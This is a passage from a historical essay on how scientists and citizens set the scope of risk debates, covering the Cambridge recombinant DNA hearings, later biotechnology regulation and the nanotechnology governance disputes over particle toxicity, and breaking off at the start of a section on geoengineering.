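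### Harvard's laboratory and the Cambridge hearings

Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a law. In February 1976 Harvard announced a public meeting about renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". The notice appeared in a local newspaper's classified advertisements and did not mention recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Few people came. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, and some of its biologists objected. One of them, Ruth Hubbard, asked whether visitors to the building might become infected. Worried scientists invited a city councillor to an internal meeting, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

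The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought the university for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called hearings for 23 June and 7 July. The NIH issued its guidelines on the day of the first hearing, and Singer brought a copy. Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" and asked them to guarantee zero risk, which none of them could honestly do.

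Other speakers asked whether the research should go ahead and who should decide, questions the Asilomar organisers had left out. Jonathan King of MIT told the council that choosing between pipettes was a scientific issue, but whether to go ahead with the research was "a social policy issue". He compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Councillor David Clem asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military, and argued that people with a vested interest in an activity should not regulate it.

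The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and set up a citizens' board to study the hazards. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) welcomed the precedent but complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers on both sides. It also warned that the moratorium did not cover the experiments the NIH considered safer. If the NIH had ranked the dangers wrongly, those experiments would threaten the city more than the suspended ones, because they had almost no physical containment.

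### What the citizens judged

The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed residents to the board, including a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a former councillor and a nun from a local hospital. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist close to Science for the People, also served. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because they would have spent their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted that he could find any without a settled view.

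The term "lay" only partly fits this group. It included a specialist in infectious diseases and a public health nurse, and its first chairman was the city's health commissioner. But none of the members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

They worked like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* records that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. They wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". In January 1977 they reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then adopted the conditions 9–0. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci voted with the rest but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

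The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set out the conditions. P3 experiments had to use a weakened, NIH-certified host strain. Laboratories had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and a community member with no tie to the institution. The city could fine a violator $200 a day and close the facility. It banned the most hazardous classes of experiment, and if the NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee had to approve the change. The ordinance applied to private companies as well as universities.

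The citizens on the Cambridge board took safety further than the biologists had. The Asilomar participants never discussed how to monitor compliance, whereas the board made monitoring central and paid more attention to laboratory workers. But the board did not go beyond safety. Sullivan had asked it whether P3 research might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City", and had told it to start by reviewing the NIH guidelines. The board wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were "beyond the scope of our charge".

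The city's legal powers help explain this, because Massachusetts towns could remove causes of sickness but had no say over patents or eugenics. People with nothing to gain from the research therefore considered much the same question as the researchers. This counts against the idea that narrowing always comes from experts protecting their own interests, although the citizens had got the question from experts.

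David Baltimore complained to the MIT provost that the city's extra rules forbade work the NIH allowed, adding, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or go as far as Cold Spring Harbor. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, had little sympathy. He thought that if safe enough organisms did not exist, that was "a motivation to create them".

The wider questions got a national hearing in March 1977, at a National Academy of Sciences forum that included clergy, philosophers and a union official. Protesters held up a banner about Hitler and the perfect race. The Harvard biologist George Wald regretted that people kept turning "with relief" to safety because it was smaller and easier to handle. Singer defended the narrow definition. She agreed that scientists and the public should consider the moral implications, but wanted this done "in broader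 contexts and with even wider participation" than the technical work on safety needed. This is the clearest form of the division-of-labour argument, and its weakness in 1977 was that nobody had yet set up those broader contexts.

### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

In June 1977 specialists in intestinal infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. To start an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive stomach acid, compete for a place in the intestine, make something harmful and spread to other people. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had become bad at several of these. The specialists concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to restore all the missing abilities at once.

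This was good evidence about epidemics of K-12, but weaker evidence about a laboratory worker who swallowed bacteria that made a hormone, since that worker could fall ill without infecting anyone. It also did not rule out K-12 passing its new DNA to a hardier relative before dying, and it had little bearing on other host species or on organisms that people meant to release. The reasoning was not entirely new. According to Fredrickson, the plasmid group had made similar calculations in its 1975 report, but the debate at Asilomar moved too fast for anyone to absorb them.

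Scientists also bred a crippled *E. coli* that detergent, bile and sunlight would kill. Researchers tried some of the supposedly dangerous experiments in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the results were reassuring. Meanwhile, reports that bacteria might soon make human insulin gave the public a concrete reason to want the research. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported that an overflow crowd attended a December 1977 NIH meeting on relaxing the guidelines. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. By the time Harvard's plans for a containment laboratory were ready, the rules no longer required one, so the university turned the space into offices instead.

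### Companies, patents and human genes

Stanford's patent application on gene splicing was pending throughout these debates, and few people knew about it. King later complained that some scientists who spoke publicly about freedom of research were filing patents and finding investors at the same time.

The courts settled whether living things could be patented. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, a participant at Asilomar, had applied in 1972 for a patent on a bacterium that could break down oil, which he had made by moving natural plasmids between bacteria, without splicing DNA. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could patent it. An activist group, the People's Business Commission, had warned the Court about the dangers of genetic engineering. Chief Justice Burger replied that such arguments belonged in Congress, where the recombinant DNA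 bills had just failed. The majority ruled only on whether a modified bacterium counted as a "manufacture" or "composition of matter" under the patent statute, and neither the Court nor Congress decided whether companies should own organisms.

The question of human genetic engineering fared better. After the ruling, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders wrote to President Carter to ask who was overseeing the field. A presidential commission studied the question and published *Splicing Life* in 1982, eight years before doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial. The commission's executive director was Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had lectured the scientists at Asilomar. By February 1990 the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, which had started with bacteria, was considering experiments that put marker genes into cancer patients. So a competent body had taken up the subject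 before it became urgent, as defenders of a narrow agenda would hope.

The towns around Boston dealt with commercial biotechnology in their own way. When the biotechnology company Biogen inquired about a site in Cambridge in 1980, the city's 1977 ordinance was no longer in force, because the city had accidentally repealed it a year after passing it. Biogen helped to revive it. The citizens' board met again to question the company and found that many buildings near the site relied on leaky wooden sewer pipes more than a century old. Biogen said it would sterilise its waste before discharging it. At a hearing in Boston, people questioned the motives of "venture capital bandits".

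Scheffler uses these cases to challenge the assumption that biotechnology firms always wanted to escape regulation. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but objected to annual permit reviews because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. Banks and landlords later asked the city for proof that a firm had gone through the city's approval process. Ninety Massachusetts communities had such rules by 2024. Scheffler argues that the rules let people ask broader questions than the scientists had in 1975. Residents did raise jobs, taxes and trust, but the rules themselves stayed close to the scientists' original subject. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines.

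### Field tests, the Coordinated Framework and crops

Containment does not help with organisms meant for use outdoors. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of "ice-minus" bacteria, which scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered so that they would not help frost form on crops. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The first sprayings took place in 1987. Few ecologists had attended Asilomar, and the NIH still had too little ecological expertise when it had to judge a release.

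The White House responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It proposed no new law and divided products among existing agencies, chiefly the Food and Drug Administration for food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture for plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides and many microbes. Officials were to judge each product and its use, regardless of how it was made. But Fredrickson notes that by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the committee that coordinated the agencies until the committee was reformed.

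Langdon Winner feared that talk of risk would lead to quick approval for anything without a substantial, quantifiable danger. The White House came close to this in 1992, when it told agencies to use their discretion to oversee releases only where the risk was "unreasonable", meaning that the reduction in risk was worth more than the cost of the oversight. Anyone worried about seed ownership or the future of small farms had to find another law or recast the worry as a claim about safety.

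Genetically modified soybeans from the United States arrived in Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new modified crops for about six years. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose rules on food safety require governments to base restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. Governments that doubted whether Europe needed these crops therefore had to argue about whether they were dangerous. Brian Wynne complained that officials in this dispute had replaced the question of need with the question of danger. Trade law, as well as the habits of scientists, led them to do so.

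### The Soviet weapons programme

When Baltimore ruled weapons out of discussion at Asilomar, he also said that recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare". *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that soon after the conference, Baltimore remarked at a meeting that an international treaty would be a good idea, and an American arms control official phoned to tell him that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered new weapons. This is further evidence that the treaty was not his reason for excluding the subject.

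The Asilomar conference had left the subject of weapons to diplomats. In 1980 the countries that had joined the Biological Weapons Convention rightly agreed that it covered recombinant DNA, but they had no way to verify that anyone obeyed it. The Soviet Union, one of those countries, had secretly started a programme to make weapons with the technique even before Asilomar. Western governments learned much of what they know about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989.

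### Krimsky, Wright and the interests of researchers

The two best-known critical histories are by people who watched the controversy closely. Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge board, wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a social history. According to Scheffler, he thought that national events soon overtook the local debates and weakened their influence.

Susan Wright's account focuses more on power. *Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994) compares American and British policy, and *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) summarises her thesis that social interests, rather than the resolution of technical problems, settled the issues. She draws on Bachrach and Baratz, whose idea of a nondecision fits her view of Congress's failure to regulate private companies. On this view, defining the problem as technical protected researchers' autonomy, because it made biologists the natural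 people to manage it and gave outsiders little claim to a say.

Some of her best evidence comes from the tapes of the 1975 conference. The plasmid working group thought military use was perhaps the greatest hazard, and wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against it. The organisers left this out. When someone asked why, Baltimore called it "a conscious decision" and said that a number of participants saw the matter as a "philosophical question of rights of free inquiry". The organisers thus dropped a warning from the meeting's own experts partly because a ban might have limited research. Berg's compromise shifted the question from the purpose of experiments back to equipment, by proposing that some experiments should not be done with "the type of containment available today".

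In August 1976 the NIH held a meeting at Bethesda to prepare its risk assessment. Wright's article *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* (1986) draws on the transcript. Some participants wanted to concentrate on epidemics because those were what frightened the public, and they expected a convincing answer to calm the controversy. They knew that other hazards were harder to dismiss. This suggests that the scientists chose the question partly for the effect of its answer, though it does not make the Falmouth conclusion wrong.

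Wright's comparison with Britain is the closest thing to an experiment. The British advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 its policy differed from the American one. After that, pressure from industry and fear of foreign competition brought the two countries' policies back into line. Wider membership therefore made only a temporary difference. Wright's thesis is open to question because in both countries the evidence of danger was weakening just as commercial interests were growing, and either could have led to the same relaxation of the rules. Scheffler's history also counts against one of Wright's assumptions, since companies with good reason to want light regulation sometimes preferred strict but stable rules.

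### The safety record

The simplest reply to the critics is that the feared harms did not occur. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hypothetical hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. On this view, the scientists had overestimated the dangers rather than hidden them, and their mistake hurt the public by delaying research. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, for example, did important cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared that the Cambridge rules would slow him down.

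How much a clean record proves depends on its length. If each experiment has a chance *p* of making someone ill, the chance of seeing no illness in *n* experiments is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For ten thousand experiments, the chance of a clean record falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so a clean record of that length makes any higher risk unlikely. It could not exclude a risk of one in a million, which would still matter if the result were an epidemic. Most of the early work also took place behind barriers, so nobody could tell whether the organisms were harmless or the containment was good. The years after 1978 are more informative because biologists did far more experiments with far less containment, and the feared epidemics still did not come. The people who thought the danger was exaggerated were right about ordinary work with K-12.

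Fredrickson refused to use this argument. He thought that people should judge the conference by what its participants could have known, not by the later benefits or the absence of disasters. By that standard, caution in 1975 was reasonable, and so was relaxing the rules when better evidence arrived. The safety record is also evidence only on the question the scientists asked, which was whether the research was safe.

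### What a wider agenda could have changed

A longer agenda would probably have made no difference to the Soviet programme, which had already begun and was being hidden by its managers from the other parties to a treaty that forbade it. It would also have added little on human genetic engineering, since the presidential commission dealt with that in time.

The strongest argument for a wider agenda concerns private laboratories. The organisers knew in 1975 that industry would use the technique on a large scale. They could have asked Congress then for a law that covered companies, before the firms had much money or influence and two years before biologists began to lobby against the bills. Congress might still have refused, but the organisers could have foreseen the gap that worried Kennedy, and ordinary legislation could have closed it.

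Field release is nearly as good a case. A few ecologists at Asilomar could have told the NIH what it would need to find out before approving any release, even though they could not have said whether ice-minus bacteria were safe. In 1984 a judge stopped a field test of the bacteria because the NIH had not done that work.

The organisers could at least have told the participants about Stanford's patent application, which Berg knew of. The Cambridge council and Congress would then have known that some of the experts advising them might profit. Disclosure is less likely to have changed the Chakrabarty ruling, which depended on the wording of a statute.

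The crop disputes are the least likely to have gone differently. They grew out of food scares, trade rules and distrust of large seed companies, most of which were still twenty years away. A statement by 150 biologists in California would have had little influence on European shoppers. Each extra subject would also have made it harder for those biologists to agree on the safety rules.

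## 1999 to the 2010s: nanotechnology and the turn to particle toxicity

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. Nanotechnology usually means making things with at least one dimension below 100 nanometres, a size at which familiar materials can behave in new ways. For example, titanium dioxide is the white pigment in paint, but its nanoparticles are transparent and still block ultraviolet light, so cosmetics companies put them in sunscreen.

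The word also had a much more ambitious meaning. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. A paper in the National Academy of Engineering's *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) describes advocates who also expected people to merge with machines and upload their minds into computers. But most of the public money went to chemists and materials scientists, who were making particles, coatings and electronic components, so people who disagreed about the dangers of nanotechnology were often talking about different technologies.

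The early worries about nanotechnology were just as varied. Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* lists miniature weapons, electronic surveillance and runaway machines. Other critics feared that a few companies would own the basic materials of future industry, or that poor countries would lose their export markets. But by about 2005, most official discussion was about whether very small particles are poisonous. This change didn't happen at a single meeting, so explaining it means following several groups over several years.

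### Self-replicating machines and the Foresight guidelines

Drexler's assemblers would be useless unless they could copy themselves. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so a machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to assemble them. Drexler imagined a machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The population after *n* rounds of copying is

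N = 2ⁿ

In ten hours, one machine could double 36 times, producing about 69 billion machines. The same growth makes an escaped replicator frightening. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario people called "grey goo".

Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for molecular manufacturing. In February 1999 it helped bring him and eleven others to a workshop in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar. The institute published the resulting guidelines in 2000. They cite the NIH rules on recombinant DNA as proof that a technical community can prepare for a danger and regulate itself. This is a generous reading, since the NIH is a federal agency.

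The guidelines' main rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Developers were to make each device depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, the same idea behind the crippled bacteria of the 1970s. They could also give devices an expiry date or have them copy themselves only when they received a broadcast signal. If a device's blueprint were encrypted, any copying error would turn it into nonsense, so the machines could not evolve.

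The Monterey group considered more issues than the Asilomar organisers had, including poverty, recycling and military use. It would not endorse a treaty because, it argued, a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. But most of its specific rules were about replicators. Lewis (2009), who wrote about nanotechnology, thought this emphasis misplaced because people had recognised early that wild replicators were a distraction. The group also wanted to restrict the means of molecular manufacturing, where possible, to "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines. Critics of corporate control could reasonably have asked who would choose these actors.

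### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to guide every atom near the site, but its many "fingers" would not fit in the space and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already position molecules precisely enough to build things. In their exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and so could not build most of what Drexler had promised. He also accused Drexler of frightening children.

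Neither man could cite an experiment that settled the matter, and Smalley's argument is stronger against some designs than others. But nobody has since built a general assembler, so giving replicators a low priority was sensible. Drexler himself helped lower that priority when he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that a molecular factory would not need free-living replicators.

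Smalley's scientific reason for setting aside grey goo did not apply to patents or surveillance, which do not require assemblers. These subjects may still have been taken less seriously because they were associated with grey goo. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* groups together, as sources of alarm, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warnings, Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, and a campaign group's 80-page report that raised the issue of new materials' toxicity.

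### How the critics helped to choose toxicity

That campaign group was the ETC Group, which had fought Monsanto over Terminator seeds under an earlier name. With *The Big Down* (2003), published that January, the group hoped to start a wide debate on nanotechnology's effects on society. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that it wanted a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing and a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It also wanted an international forum to evaluate new technologies.

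By April the group had narrowed its argument. ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) called for a moratorium because companies were making and selling nanomaterials that nobody had tested for safety. The group kept its wider concerns, and later that month it argued that an industry that could not be trusted with nanoparticles would have no credibility with more sophisticated applications. Toxicity was a good test case for campaigners because a government can't easily defend the absence of a safety test. It is much harder to find an official responsible for answering objections to corporate power.

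The tactic worked, at least for toxicity. ETC Group's *Nanotech* (2004) noted that Europeans and North Americans were openly discussing health and environmental risks, in sharp contrast to a year earlier. The moratorium did not happen. Some believers in molecular manufacturing opposed a ban, and Nanotechnology Now published their argument that a global shutdown would drive the research underground.

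In *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*, Rip and van Amerom trace how advocates of precaution first pictured the danger as grey goo, and how nanoparticle safety then rose up the agenda. They call the shift irreversible. In a later chapter, *De facto governance of nanotechnologies* (2019), Rip is struck by how much governance had developed without any particular actor being responsible for it. Some of industry's fiercest critics had also pushed nanoparticle safety, so this account fits the evidence better than one in which industry or scientists imposed the subject.

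### The 2004 report by the British academies

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, claims that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted the academies to declare the technology safe and so "park" the controversy. The study did not end the controversy.

The academies' report discussed surveillance and privacy, military use, human enhancement, and a possible gap between countries with the technology and those without, but its firmest recommendations were on nanoparticles. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances even when the same chemical was already on sale in larger pieces. It also recommended that factories and laboratories treat them as hazardous and keep them out of waste as far as possible, and that nobody use free nanoparticles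 to clean up polluted land until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The summary of the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) calls nanoparticles "one small area of nanotechnologies" while stressing the immediate need for research on them. The academies therefore knew they were giving priority to a small part of the subject. They had a decent reason, because the particles were already in products, whereas most of the other worries were about the future. They recommended public dialogue and social research for the wider questions.

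Even research on particle toxicity got little money at first. The academies had proposed a research centre costing £5–6 million a year. In 2007 the government's own science advisers found that the government had been spending about £600,000 a year on research into the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2003 that called for a broader study of responsible development, covering self-replicating machines, artificial intelligence and the enhancement of human intelligence, among other things. The resulting chapter in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) opens with environmental health and safety, including toxicology. The committee also noted the importance of involving the public in discussions of ethical and social issues.

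### What the Nano Risk Framework asked companies to measure

The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a draft Nano Risk Framework in February 2007 and the final version in June. It was a voluntary procedure for any organisation that made or used nanomaterials. Suppose that a company wants to strengthen a plastic car bumper with carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon a few nanometres across. It would go through six steps:

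1. Describe the nanotubes and the bumper, and collect what is already known about both.
2. Profile the nanotubes' properties, hazards and exposures from factory to scrapyard.
3. Evaluate the risks by combining those profiles, and identify the gaps in the data.
4. Work out how to control the risks, for instance with sealed equipment, ventilation or a different form of the material.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, document the reasons and act on the decision.
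6. Review the decision regularly and whenever new evidence appears.

Most of the work is in the second step. The company must determine the nanotubes' composition, shape, range of sizes, surface area, solubility and tendency to clump. It then needs tests for short-term toxicity, usually in animals that breathe the material, and for skin irritation and genetic damage. It also needs tests on fish, water fleas and algae, and evidence on whether the nanotubes persist in the environment or build up in living things. For exposure, it must estimate what workers breathe, what drivers touch, and what escapes when someone shreds or burns the bumper. Where it lacks data, it must assume a reasonable worst case or run the test.

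Surface area is on the list because weight alone can mislead. A sphere of diameter *d* has a ratio of surface to volume of

S/V = 6/d

If a factory replaces a powder with one whose particles are a hundredth of the diameter, the same weight has a hundred times the surface area for chemical reactions and a million times as many particles. A safety limit set in milligrams would allow the same weight of either powder.

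The procedure could lead a company to decide against using a material. DuPont tried it on iron nanoparticles, which other firms were injecting into the ground to clean up polluted water, and decided not to use them at its own sites until it knew more about what they turned into. But none of the measurements concern who holds the patent on the nanotubes or whether people need stronger bumpers.

### The civil-society coalition's objections

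On 12 April 2007, after the draft framework appeared but before the final version, a coalition rejected it in the Civil Society-Labor Coalition's *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007). Gale, in *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise*, counts 20 groups, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the United Steelworkers. The letter, which the ETC Group also published in full, calls the framework "at best, a public relations campaign". The signatories argued that companies had often used voluntary rules to delay binding ones, and that industry was usurping the public's role in government oversight. They had refused to comment on the draft because they expected DuPont and Environmental Defense to use their participation to make the framework look legitimate.

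The coalition's refusal had a drawback, because when critics stay away, whoever writes a narrow document can truthfully say that nobody asked for a wider one. Still, the coalition's doubts about voluntary schemes were well founded. A British scheme for companies to report their nanomaterials began in September 2006 and had received six submissions by the following April. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a similar scheme in 2008, 29 companies and trade associations reported on 123 materials, and the agency estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials probably on sale had not been reported.

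Environmental Defense also thought voluntary rules were not enough. In the group's *EPA's Actions on Health Risks of Nanomaterials Called "Too Little, Too Late"*, its scientist Richard Denison attacks the agency for proposing an open-ended voluntary programme with "no plan B". The two environmental camps were closer on regulation than the open letter suggests. They differed more over whether to work with a chemical company and what the debate should be about. In Technology Law Source's *Environmental Defense Not Green Enough According to New Coalition* (2007), lawyers praised the framework for concentrating on immediate health and safety issues.

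In July, 44 organisations signed a programme of their own, published by the International Center for Technology Assessment, an American campaign group. ICTA's *Principles for the Oversight of Nanotechnologies and Nanomaterials* (2007) has eight principles:

- a precautionary foundation, summed up as "no health and safety data, no market"
- mandatory rules specific to nanomaterials
- protection of the public and workers
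- protection of the environment
- transparency, including labels on products
- public participation
- attention to broader impacts
- liability for manufacturers

The seventh principle covers most of what DuPont and Environmental Defense had left out. In it, the signatories warn that patents on fundamental nanomaterials "may amount to privatizing the building blocks of the natural world". They worry about poor countries that depend on exporting commodities that new materials could replace, and they object to the large share of research money going to the military. Elsewhere they ask that social needs, identified through open discussion, drive the design of the technology.

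Yet the alliance, though formed to widen the agenda, relied mainly on the argument about harm to health. Most of the document is about toxicity and exposure, and the signatories had plenty of evidence on these subjects. *Consumer Reports*, for example, had tested eight sunscreens that contained zinc oxide or titanium dioxide. All eight contained nanoparticles, but only one manufacturer had disclosed this.

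### Asking the public earlier

In *See-through Science* (2004), James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis of the British think tank Demos argued for "upstream engagement", which means involving the public while scientists and funders are still deciding what to develop, before investments and habits make a technology hard to change. People could then ask why anyone wanted this technology instead of another, who would control it and who would benefit. Many supporters were thinking of the dispute over genetically modified crops, in which officials had consulted the public only at the end.

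Public debate was difficult because most people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. In an American survey cited by ICTA, 53 per cent had heard nothing about it and another 28 per cent "just a little". The Rathenau Institute's *Ten lessons for a nanodialogue* (2008) reported the same problem in the Netherlands, where many people did not know that products with nanoparticles were already on sale, and concluded that there was no standard formula for a useful debate. Organisers had to explain the technology before asking for opinions, so their explanations could easily shape the answers.

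When researchers left the subject open, people talked mainly about concerns other than toxicity. *Understanding Public Debate on Nanotechnologies*, by von Schomberg, Macnaghten and colleagues, includes results from the European project DEEPEN. Its researchers listened to discussion groups and identified five stories that participants kept using to make sense of nanotechnology: be careful what you wish for, Pandora's box, messing with nature, being kept in the dark, and the rich getting richer while the poor get poorer. Pandora's box has some connection with safety testing, but the other stories are mostly about desire, nature, secrecy and inequality. There were too few groups to show how common these concerns were, but the results do show that people had them without prompting from a campaign.

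The best evidence of a dialogue changing a decision comes from Britain. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, was preparing to pay for research on nanotechnology in medicine. It held workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. Each group met twice so that people could learn about the possible applications before comparing them. Participants liked research on preventing disease and detecting it early. They were less keen on "theranostics", devices that would diagnose an illness and treat it automatically, partly because patients would lose control. The physicist Richard Jones, who advised the council, reported that the council used these views in choosing what to fund and left theranostics out of its call for proposals.

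France held a much larger debate with less effect. Its national commission for public debate planned 17 meetings between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters who thought the government had already made its decisions disrupted several of them, and the organisers had to cancel some and hold others behind closed doors. From 2013 France required companies to declare nanomaterials they made, imported or distributed in quantities of 100 grams or more a year. This was the first national register of its kind, but parliament had set the goal of creating one in August 2009, two months before the first meeting, which gives some support to the protesters' complaint.

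### Neglected particles and paid-for social research

The strongest defence of the turn to toxicity is that the hazard was real. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. Because the injections bypassed the lungs, the experiment could not show how much a worker would have to breathe in to fall ill. It still gave manufacturers a good reason to prefer short or tangled nanotubes.

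Governments had also neglected the hazard. Andrew Maynard, a nanoparticle safety expert at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, estimated that the United States spent only $11 million on highly relevant risk research in 2005, when its nanotechnology programme cost about $1 billion. Companies wanted more spending too, and toxicity was a subject on which they and environmental groups could agree. In a joint statement, the American Chemistry Council and others, including DuPont, BASF and two large environmental groups, said they had been urging the government for three years to pay more attention to health and environmental risks.

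The wider questions also received public money. In 2005 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $6 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for centres to study nanotechnology in society. This was more than the recombinant DNA debate had received at such an early stage.

It is harder to find decisions that the money changed. In March 2008 the Arizona centre helped organise a National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which 74 people at six sites across the country studied the use of nanotechnology for human enhancement. They met for a weekend at the start and another at the end, held online sessions in between, and wrote recommendations. No government body had promised to act on the recommendations, and no law or funding rule is known to have come from them. The centre had more success inside laboratories. Erik Fisher placed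 social scientists there for 12 weeks at a time to ask researchers about their choices as they made them, and he reported that some researchers changed their materials, equipment or handling of waste as a result.

Together with the British funding call, these cases show that social research could change a decision when the decision-maker took part. The decision-makers who did so were laboratory scientists and one research council. Patent offices and defence ministries, which controlled much of what the NGO coalition cared about, did not take part on similar terms. Under White House principles from 2011, as summarised by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, agencies are to consider "safety, health and environmental impacts, and exposure mitigation" when managing risks.

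### The five checks applied to nanotechnology

Critics of the narrow focus on particle toxicity can easily show that wider concerns came first. The Foresight group had written about weapons and poverty by 2000, and the ETC Group, Congress and the British academies had all raised wider questions by 2004.

The agenda can't be attributed to experts protecting themselves. DuPont had a commercial interest in nanomaterials, and chemists like Smalley had reason to keep their field apart from Drexler's, but campaigners, trade unions and environmental groups with nothing to sell also pressed for attention to toxicity. Some of these groups also wanted the other questions answered, but they had far less influence on those.

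The scientific case against self-replicating machines was made publicly at the time, and in 2004 the academies explained why nanoparticles were urgent. Neither reason explains why patents on nanomaterials, which companies were already seeking, were left out. Lewis, defending Asilomar's narrow agenda, wondered whether a parallel series of discussions with a wider community would have reduced the later controversy over biotechnology. Nanotechnology had such discussions, but in most cases nobody was required to respond to them.

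The available controls were poorly suited to the chosen risk, which counts strongly against the critics. According to ICTA, there was no accepted standard method of measuring workers' exposure in 2007, and some experts wanted as many as 16 physical and chemical properties assessed where toxicologists usually measured two or three. Toxicity did fit existing law, because governments already had agencies for chemicals, workplaces and cosmetics that could take up the new particles once somebody had worked out how to measure them.

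Those agencies did act, though slowly. From 2013, the European Union required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials, and the EPA issued a mandatory reporting rule in 2017. Nobody has built the replicators, and nanomaterials have not caused the commodity markets that the NGO coalition worried about to collapse. Patent offices kept granting patents under their ordinary rules, and no public body decided whether a company should be able to own a basic nanomaterial.

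## 2009 to 2026: geoengineering and the limits of research codes

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the Earth's climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. One kind, carbon removal, takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it in the ground, in plants or in the sea. For example, adding iron to parts of the ocean that have too little of it would help plankton grow and absorb more carbon dioxide. The other kind, solar geoengineering, reflects some sunlight back into space but doesn't remove carbon dioxide. Its best-known form would put sulphur particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth cooled by about half a degree Celsius for about two years.

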